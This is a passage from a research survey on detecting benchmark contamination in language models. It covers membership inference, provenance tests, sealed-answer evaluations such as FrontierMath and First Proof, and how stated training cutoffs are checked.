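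The guarantee holds only if the order is arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or groups similar ones together, even an unexposed model may give the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU have this problem. As a check, they ran the same tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature, and found nothing significant on the other seven benchmarks. They recommend that authors shuffle a benchmark before releasing it and say so. The order then works like a canary, drawn from more than 10^2500 possible orders for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

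The test also works only if the model was trained on the questions in their published order. It cannot detect the dataset if the developer split the file into separate questions and mixed them with other training examples.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses the probability a model gives to a single text to guess whether the text was in its training data. A text can also get a high probability because it is easy to predict. Some methods correct for this by using only the least probable tokens, or by comparing the model's loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Others compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text.

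Researchers often summarise the results with AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. But someone who claims that a particular text was used in training needs to be right about that text. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring how many training texts a method finds while wrongly flagging at most, say, 0.1% of other texts. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

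Many apparent successes came from comparing old texts with new ones. The popular benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training examples and text from 2023 onward as unseen examples. An article about a storm in February 2023 differs from an older one in its dates, names and topics, so a method can separate the two groups without detecting anything about training. Simple classifiers with no access to the model can beat the published methods on several such benchmarks.

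Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed most of these differences. They used the open training data of the OLMo 2 models and matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary, and on quality and date where they could. A classifier that only counted words then scored an AUC of 0.50, so no obvious difference in vocabulary remained. The best of 18 membership methods averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved AUCs by as much as 0.42, far more than the real signal. School maths problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text, so an average can hide useful results for some benchmarks.

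### One document and thirteen pairs

In a stronger experiment, researchers choose at random which texts go into training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion weights. They arranged their own documents in 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training in the original order, but replaced a small part of the data with the chosen documents. The original model, which had been trained on none of these documents, served as a nearly perfect reference.

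One document from each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents was inserted once into the training data. The inserted document became more predictable relative to its partner in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure does leave a trace. But methods without a reference model had AUCs of at most 0.57. Even with the original model as a reference, the main method found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%.

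That is too weak to support accusations. If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the method would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 998 others. Detection improves with more copies. For arXiv papers, the share found at the same false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure for repeated copies rests on only about 100 pairs.

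Collections are much easier to test than single documents. With the original model as reference, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The same chance required 14 pairs with a reference trained on the same data in another order, and 87 with a public checkpoint from before this stage of training. A benchmark has hundreds of questions, but the calculation requires a similar unseen partner for each one.

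The test needs unseen partner papers of the same kind because training on thousands of arXiv papers also made the model better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. This gain was nearly twice the extra gain from training on a particular paper. Without the partners, an accuser would mostly be measuring whether the model had trained on the subject, and adding more papers to the comparison would not remove this error.

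### The false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can never prove that a commercial model trained on particular data. A convincing accuser must know how often a model trained the same way, but without the disputed text, would look equally suspicious. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory by training many such models, but an outsider does not know the rest of a company's training data and could not afford to repeat the training.

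*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare a text with similar unseen texts from tests that compare a model with others trained without the text. Outsiders can usually make only the first comparison, and it can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models trained without it happen to predict very well, while none of those models predicts any of the comparison texts well. The false-positive rate estimated from the comparison texts is zero, but the true rate for this text is 50%.

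They consider two better ways to choose the unseen texts. The first compares texts published just before the training cutoff with texts published just after it. This reduces differences in style but works only for texts from that short period. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that source a year earlier. The second compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, and other people may have quoted it, which causes the same problem as the many web pages about Harry Potter.

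This is a demanding standard, and weaker evidence can still justify asking a developer questions. The results with a retrained reference also show that a good comparison is possible when the training recipe and data are public, but in that case anyone can search the data directly and has little need for a statistical test.

The objection does not apply when somebody made a random choice that could have influenced the model only through training. Random canaries meet this condition, and so does a benchmark shuffled before release.

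### Whether one model descends from another

Developers usually make such a choice themselves when they shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that order to test whether one model is built on another. The effect of each document fades as training continues, so if Bob builds his model from Alice's, it should give slightly higher probabilities to the documents Alice used late in training than to those she used early. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, even if its developer used the same documents in another random order.

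The test computes the correlation between documents' positions in Alice's training and their probabilities under Bob's model. These correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a developer can check very many documents. With a million documents, a correlation of 0.01 would occur by chance less than once in 10^23 tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. All but six had p-values of about 10^-8 or less. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that one widely used Pythia model appears to be mislabelled. According to its documentation, duplicates were removed from its training data, but the model's probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

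A model built on another inherits whatever the first one learned, including anything it learned from a benchmark, so a claim that a model was not exposed to a dataset also depends on the training data of any model it was built on.

The tester needs the order of Alice's training data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tester also needs the probabilities from Bob's model, or enough of its answers to estimate them. If the tester has only text that Bob has published, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but Alice has to retrain the last part of her model several times on reshuffled data. Most experiments with this second version used tiny models.

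All the models in the main experiments started from the original weights, so the results do not show whether the test would recognise a student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers.

### What counts as being in the training set

Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence that requires no planted string. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. In its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, *The New York Times* presented articles that GPT-4 had reproduced this way.

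Even this does not prove that the passage itself was a training document. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model, found passages it could complete word for word, deleted them from the data and trained it again from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages when the researchers deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they deleted any text that shared a short run of tokens with a passage.

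Some of the remaining completions came from near-copies that the filter had missed. The model could produce others without having seen a copy, such as "Part IV" after "Part I, Part II, Part III". The researchers also fine-tuned a model to complete a chosen passage exactly, using altered text that shared no such runs with the passage, so a search of the training data would have found no match.

So whether a text was "in the training set" depends on the rule for a match, and researchers use very different ones.

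| What counts as a match | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| A run of 50 characters in common | GPT-4 |
| Runs of 8 tokens in common | Llama 3 |
| At least 20% of the text's runs of 13 tokens | Shi and colleagues |
| A run of at least 40 words in common | Banaei and colleagues |
| The same task, or a more general one that includes it | Spiesberger and colleagues |

A translated exam question would usually count as absent under the first four rules and present under the last. Liu argues that the definition should match the consequences people care about. For a benchmark score, the last rule is the most relevant because the concern is whether the training data revealed how to solve the question. In a copyright case, the exact wording may matter more. A developer who denies having trained on a text should therefore state which rule the search used.

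### Contamination that the tests miss

A very small p-value is good evidence of exposure if the test's assumptions hold, but a large one shows only that this test did not find any. Oren and colleagues infer from their planted test sets that the public models they examined had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This inference from a negative result is reasonable because they had measured what the test could detect. The models could still have seen a single copy, a reworded copy, or a copy whose trace had faded.

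Traces of a dataset can fade as training continues. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The usual later training weakened the traces much less, with 89% of the average effect remaining after fine-tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning, but the researchers could see it because they had put the reference model through the same steps.

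Outsiders without such a reference are in a worse position. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. Several detection methods could at first distinguish those questions from the other half. After reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, most methods did much worse, though one model's benchmark scores were still about 7 points too high. Reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training, so an honest developer could hide accidental contamination without knowing it.

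Most methods performed close to chance even when the contaminated fine-tuning was the last stage of training. The models had become more confident on both the seen and unseen halves of each benchmark. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. A test that looks for a difference between seen and unseen questions can therefore miss contamination that inflates scores on both.

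Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning, when a model practises on the test questions and gets a reward for correct answers. The model never has to predict a written solution, so the usual signal of contamination may not appear. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing methods had average AUCs of 0.42 to 0.59 for this kind of contamination. Their method asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern both times, it may have learned one rewarded way to reach the answer.

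This raised the average AUC to 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another. These figures are imprecise because two of the four tests were AIME mathematics competitions with only 30 questions each. They are also too low to support a claim about a single question. Missing this kind of contamination may do less harm, because adding benchmark questions to reinforcement learning made no significant difference to scores in the short training runs by Wang and colleagues.

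Paraphrases and translations are harder to detect because most of these methods test for familiarity with exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that even small changes in wording can alter a method's result. A developer with access to the training data can detect them better. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of NVIDIA's open models, the developers compared every sample of their later-stage training data with the questions in 30 benchmarks. They then used a language model to check the closest matches for paraphrases and leaked answers as well as direct copies. The 20,671 samples they removed made up about 0.09% of the data and matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

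## Tests with sealed answers, from 2023

Statistical tests look for contamination in an existing model, but an evaluation's creators can also try to prevent contamination by keeping the answers secret. In a commit-reveal evaluation, they commit to the answers with a hash or encryption before anyone attempts the test, and reveal them afterwards.

### Answer keys made of hashes

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes an early design in which the answers are never revealed. The design is meant to test models for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, where a published answer key would amount to a manual. A hashmark is a list of readable questions with hashed answers. Making one takes four steps.

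1. Each expert writes questions and answers, and hashes every answer together with the text of its question.
2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash these answers in the same way and return the hashes.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

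A developer tests a model by hashing the model's answers and comparing those hashes with the published ones. The auditor never sees a readable answer, but matching hashes from several experts are evidence that the answer is right. Each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling gives a different hash.

A hashmark can't include the secret random number that an ordinary hash commitment uses, because anyone who knows the answer has to be able to compute its hash. An attacker can therefore hash guesses too, and needs at most two guesses for a yes-or-no question. Including the question in the hash only stops the attacker from reusing one table of hashes across many questions.

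Bricman's remedy is a slow hash function, set to take about a minute on one processor core. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all would take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers. If one in 100 of its suggestions is right, an attacker can hash all 100 to find it. Bricman accepts this, and aims to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the information.

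Outsiders can't check the scores either, so a developer could claim a perfect score or hide a worrying one. Bricman suggested a zero-knowledge proof of the whole test run, but this was far from practical in 2023. A hashmark therefore mainly helps developers who honestly want to find out what their own model can answer.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

Many test makers keep their questions and answers private. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this with most of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems, while every other available model solved less than 2%.

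Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in early 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the test, commissioning 300 problems that it owned. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set, so the set could not have been used to check the December score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, which Epoch AI could not disclose without the company's permission.

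None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, though only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said, in comments quoted by Search Engine Journal, that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set.

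Glazer said that Epoch AI was choosing the holdout problems at random, which should make them about as hard as the rest. A model that had learned the other 250 answers would then do worse on the holdout set. But only a large gap would be convincing, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems has about a 5% chance of solving seven or fewer out of 50. Glazer had also promised a test with "zero prior exposure", but a company that has the 50 problems can hire mathematicians to solve them.

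In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the December figure probably came from a version using more computing power. The drop is weak evidence about contamination, because reducing computing power could also lower an uncontaminated model's score.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the test. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the errors because only twelve problems are public, which is a different weakness of private tests.

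A private test set proves nothing to outsiders by itself. They have to trust its owner to have the right answers, keep them secret and grade fairly, and trust everyone with access not to train on them. A published hash of each version would remove the small worry that somebody changed the answers between two models' runs.

### First Proof, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians began a more open experiment by publishing ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each question, and none of the proofs had appeared online. They posted the proofs encrypted, promised to decrypt them on 13 February, and invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system, with web search allowed. Daniel Spielman, one of the eleven, told Scientific American that almost all papers about the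 use of language models came from the companies that make them.

A proof can take many forms, so comparing hashes can't show whether a submission is right. Mathematicians have to read it, and the official proof helps them. Encryption suits this purpose because people can save the locked file in advance and open their own copy once the organisers release the key. That proves the official answers existed when the copy was saved, and that the organisers did not adjust them after seeing what the AI systems produced. (Some common encryption methods let a cheat prepare a file that opens to two different texts with two different keys. Publishing a hash of the proofs alongside the file prevents this.)

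The encryption could not show that the proofs were new. The organisers believed that none of the answers had appeared in public, but when they opened the file, two problems turned out to be contaminated. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that a nearly identical proof already existed for problem 9. For problem 1, a web archive held a proof sketch from the site of its author, Martin Hairer, though the models failed to fill its gaps.

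The organisers had tried public models on the problems before the launch. The models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A proof of problem 9 was already available, so problem 10 is the only success with no known contamination.

Companies reported higher totals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten proofs from an unreleased model had "a high chance of being correct". In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), six days after posting the proofs, OpenAI withdrew the one for problem 2, leaving problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Google DeepMind also claimed six, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a blog post that relies heavily on chatbot answers. None of these totals is official, because the organisers did not grade the submissions.

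Even specialists can find such proofs hard to judge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two submissions by DeepMind's system Aletheia for problem 7. One is valid, and the other contains a fatal error that the paper calls "highly concealed".

### Human help and a moving model

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had read them. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems they chose the best of several attempts, which is a mild form of selective disclosure. The company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

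Howlett notes that First Proof's rules barred mathematical input from people. The human help that OpenAI's model received may have been slight, but outsiders can't measure it because OpenAI's researchers kept no clear record of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. The company later described a way to get similar results without human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

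The model also changed during the week. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could at first solve problems 9 and 10, and that as training continued it solved problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The weights that solved problem 4 were therefore newer than the published questions, so dates alone cannot rule out that training included online discussion of those questions. Nothing suggests that it did, and the official proofs were still sealed.

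### Proofs posted after the opening

Encrypting the official answers commits the organisers to them, but does not commit test-takers to their own answers. The official answers were due to open just before midnight on 13 February, and OpenAI posted its proofs at midnight Pacific time, at most a few hours later. Pachocki had claimed to have solved six in an earlier social media post. The post's ID number encodes when it appeared, about 7:44 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February, so OpenAI did not pick those six by comparing its proofs with the official ones.

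Proving that nobody altered the proofs after the official answers were opened requires a hash of the whole file, published beforehand. OpenAI's account of 20 February gives only the time of posting, so any hash would have to be found in what the company published before midnight. Without one, the evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. A few hours is a short time to rewrite ten research-level proofs, and anyone copying the official answers would be unlikely to have got problem 2 wrong. Entrants who posted days later without a hash can't make the same argument.

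A challenge run by the Ramanujan Machine project in summer 2026 also has entrants seal their answers. Its website lists a SHA-256 hash for each submission, with the entrant's name and the time to the second. The names let readers see when one person has submitted several files and could later reveal only the best one.

### The second round

The organisers took over the testing for the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that mostly address problems from February.

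| Weakness in the first round | Rule in the second round |
|---|---|
| People could help the model or choose its best attempt | The organisers ran each system once, on machines they controlled, for up to 24 hours and with no human input |
| Outsiders could not use the model that a company had tested | Only publicly available models could take part, alone or inside a program whose code the organisers would publish |
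| Entrants did not have to show how they got their proofs | The organisers published every output, log and cost |
| Nobody officially graded the proofs | Two or three specialists judged each proof without knowing which system wrote it |
| Companies kept the questions from the trial runs for days or weeks | Authors could try questions only on services that agreed to store nothing |
| Existing proofs turned up after the launch | The organisers dropped two candidate problems after trial runs found the key result in the literature |

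Each author also stated in advance what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was. This made it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that a problem had been easy.

Entrants handed over their code and never received the questions, so the organisers had less need to commit publicly to the answers beforehand. They published the problems, the human proofs and the results together on 10 June. Unless an outsider holds a hash from before the tests, readers have to trust the organisers that the human proofs were written before then, but they no longer have to trust the entrants' word that no human helped.

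The referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The table counts the first two ratings as passes.

| System | Passes, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, asked once per problem | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

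Together, the systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. ProofCouncil mainly uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem on its own, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves the problem out and reports six solved out of nine, against four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The reason for leaving it out is sensible, but with a rule for failed runs set in advance, readers would not have had to choose between two scores.

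In the trial runs, earlier or weaker models had failed on all ten problems, so these problems were not a typical sample of research questions. The passes therefore don't show what share of everyday research problems a system can solve.

### Proofs close to the literature

Published work still influenced answers to carefully selected problems. Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved a famous problem about the shortest paper Möbius band, set the systems a variant that his published theorem did not directly answer. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil copied some parts of the proof almost line by line, including the labels T, B, D and H, without citing him.

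Schwartz foresaw this in his advance statement, which said that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He expected a good graduate student who knew the paper could do it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. So a pass on this problem is good evidence that a system can find and adapt a proof, which is a useful research skill, but weak evidence that it can invent one.

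Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, is better evidence of originality. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the official one and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. The different route is also evidence against a leak, because a leaked proof would more likely have led to the same argument.

### The third round

The organisers ran a third round in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. This time a wrong proof could score below zero, while submitting no answer scored zero. The organisers wanted to discourage convincing nonsense, which had taken up much of the referees' time.

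*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, none. Siege declined to answer five problems and passed three of the five it attempted. Between them, the systems solved all ten. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 in total, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

The rise since June is large, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in June. The referees had passed six of its proofs, so the announcement is right only if its failed run on problem 6 counts as a success.

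### Questions sent to a company's servers

Encrypting the answers does not protect the questions, which testers have to send to the developer if it hosts the model. Before the February launch, the organisers tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. As they read the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat longer after separating it from the user's identity, and Google could keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer had seen it.

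A question sent to OpenAI in late January could therefore still have been on its servers when the challenge began. Storing a chat does not mean training on it, and these chats contained the models' attempts but not the official proofs. At most, a company could have seen some of the questions early, though the organisers could not have proved that none did.

In the second round, the organisers tried out questions only through services that promised to store nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they left it out of the trial runs and knew less about how hard the problems would be for it. The official run did send it all ten questions. The risk of storage mattered little by then, because testing began on 28 May and the organisers published everything on 10 June, after which nobody would use those questions as a secret test again.

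The risk is greater for a private test that its owner reuses. When Epoch AI runs FrontierMath on a model hosted by its developer, that company receives the questions, even if it had no access to them before. A question is therefore reliably unseen only the first time its owner sends it to a given company. Epoch AI can withhold the solutions, but the company could work out its own or train on similar problems. An agreement to delete the questions helps, though outsiders can't check that the company has deleted them.

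Using each question once avoids this but takes a lot of work. The First Proof organisers estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable questions a year, and each graded round needed about 30 referees. Once the answers are public, the same questions are much weaker evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later test of another system on the October problems. The researchers worked offline, removed the authors' advance statements from the input and had a second language model compare the results with the published answers. Readers have to trust that these precautions kept the answers from the system, whereas in October the organisers ensured it by controlling the test themselves.

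Epoch AI has also built a test with no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models tested solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a solution might still draw heavily on published work. A test of this kind also loses problems over time, because later models can train on published solutions.

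## Stated training cutoffs and attempts to measure them

Statistical tests check for one dataset at a time. A training cutoff can rule out more, because a developer that used no data from after a certain date cannot have trained on any test written later, even in paraphrase. Many benchmark designers rely on this. *ECP-Bench* (2026), for instance, infers from stated cutoffs that none of the models it evaluates could have memorised its content. The inference holds only if the stated date is accurate and applies to all the data the developer trained the model on.

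### Several cutoffs for one model

Developers publish at least three kinds of cutoff date: the end of the pretraining data, the end of the data for later training stages, and the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. This reliability date can be earlier than the end of the training data, because a model may learn little from the small amount of text about the final months.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date |
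|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | July 2025 (training data) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | September 2025 (pretraining data) | May 2026 (later training data) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 (knowledge) | 6 August 2026 (data collection) |

The Nemotron dates come from Kadam's October 2026 review. NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), likewise describes new pretraining code collected from GitHub up to 30 September 2025. Treating September 2025 as the model's cutoff would miss eight months of later data.

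Researchers can find different cutoff dates for the same model. For Haiku 4.5, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses February 2025 as the official date, while *norregel* (2026), a test of dated figures in Norwegian law, uses 31 July 2025. A test written in April 2025 would therefore fall after the first cutoff but before the second. *norregel* also records a quotation from each page where a developer states a cutoff, with the page's address and SHA-256 hash, which is useful because developers can edit these pages.

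Kadam found stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss, to June 2026, for Anthropic's current models and the pretraining of xAI's Grok 4.7. xAI disclosed that Grok 4.6's "supplemental training" used data generated as late as June 2026. Google states a March 2026 cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash but, according to Li and colleagues, warns that the model's knowledge of some domains ends in January 2025.

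Kadam found no stated cutoff for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, and Li and colleagues found none for Qwen's either. Yet *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists dates "as published by each developer" for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (December 2025), Qwen3.8 27B (September 2025) and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 (January 2026), and *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models with a stated cutoff. The developers may have published these dates somewhere the other researchers did not look, but a reader would need the original pages to tell which account is right.

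*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) found no official cutoff for five open-weight models, so it used their release dates instead. This is safe for downloadable weights, since a file cannot contain anything learned after its release. It is less safe for a model on a company's servers, which the company may change after release.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard form. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The form asks for the latest date on which the developer acquired or collected training data, and for the period in which it crawled the web. The European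 Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

For a non-exposure claim, the latest collection date is more useful than a knowledge cutoff, because nobody can collect a document before it exists. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period of about March 2013 to May 2026, and reports "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". The August date is 14 weeks after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. *BioStudyBench* tests GPT-6 Astra on studies that first appeared after June 2026, later than every knowledge cutoff it lists. If OpenAI was still collecting data in early August, the training data could include studies published in July.

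OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt because, taken literally, it limits only "some data". OpenAI also discloses in the form that it may train on users' ChatGPT and Codex conversations, depending on their settings, so a test question typed into ChatGPT could end up in the data. It also discloses that it trained GPT-6 Astra on text generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which could pass on what those models had learned from a test.

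Other summaries are vaguer. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek's summary for V4.1 gives May 2025 for some materials and a crawling period of roughly 2024 to 2026. They found no overall cutoff for the version they tested. The Commission allows some of this vagueness, since for certain items, including the collection period, developers need to give only information that is relevant and practicable to obtain.

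The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. But the Commission's notice rules out checking whether a developer used specific content, the kind of check needed in a dispute about a leaked test. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, criticised many as vague or incomplete, and noted press reports that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

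California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose similar dates. They must publish a high-level description of their training datasets, including when they collected the data, whether collection is continuing, and when they first used each dataset. The law names no agency to check these descriptions.

### Old text in new collections

Nobody routinely checks the stated dates, so researchers have tried to measure cutoffs from the models themselves. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues measured how well a model predicted different dated versions of a source, such as Wikipedia articles as they stood in successive months. They took the best-predicted month as the model's "effective cutoff" for that source. They found that effective cutoffs can differ between sources within one model and are often much earlier than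 the stated date.

One reason is that recent web crawls contain a lot of old text. Suppose a training collection includes one copy of a Wikipedia article as it stood in 2023, plus 20 slightly different copies of the 2019 version from other websites. A filter for exact duplicates would keep them all, and the model would probably predict the 2019 wording best. The effective cutoff for that article would then be 2019, even though the collection also included the 2023 version.

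For RedPajama-7B, whose training data runs to June 2023, the method dates the Wikipedia text to June 2019, a gap of four years. For the older Pythia models, the gap is only six months. The method also requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text.

### Questions about the news

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which needs only a model's answers. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven per week. Each asks about something hard to predict, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

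Grok-4's score averaged about 1.7 until late 2024. It then fell in two steps, dated 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the share of questions the model refused to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. This fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, its answer was about a year too early (November 2023 in their text, October 2023 in their table).

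| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
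| DeepSeek V3.1 | none found | October 2023 | July 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues found a stated cutoff for 23 of their 35 models. The last drop in score came before the stated month for 17 of these, in the same month for three and after it for three. gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.72 even on older news, so its ten-month gap may reflect poor recall of news more than where its training data ends.

The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, followed by more selective updates. But their results show a drop on 19 or 26 February 2023 for 11 models from nine developers. It seems unlikely that all nine developers stopped collecting data in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may contain less text about later events.

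Refusals can also make a measured cutoff earlier than the real one. After its last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions. A model trained to decline questions about recent events may still know some of the answers, and its refusals would hide this.

### The year in a model's grammar

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, inferred the date from verb tenses. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". For years well in the past, the past tense is more probable. The first year in which it becomes less probable than the alternatives is the model's implied current year.

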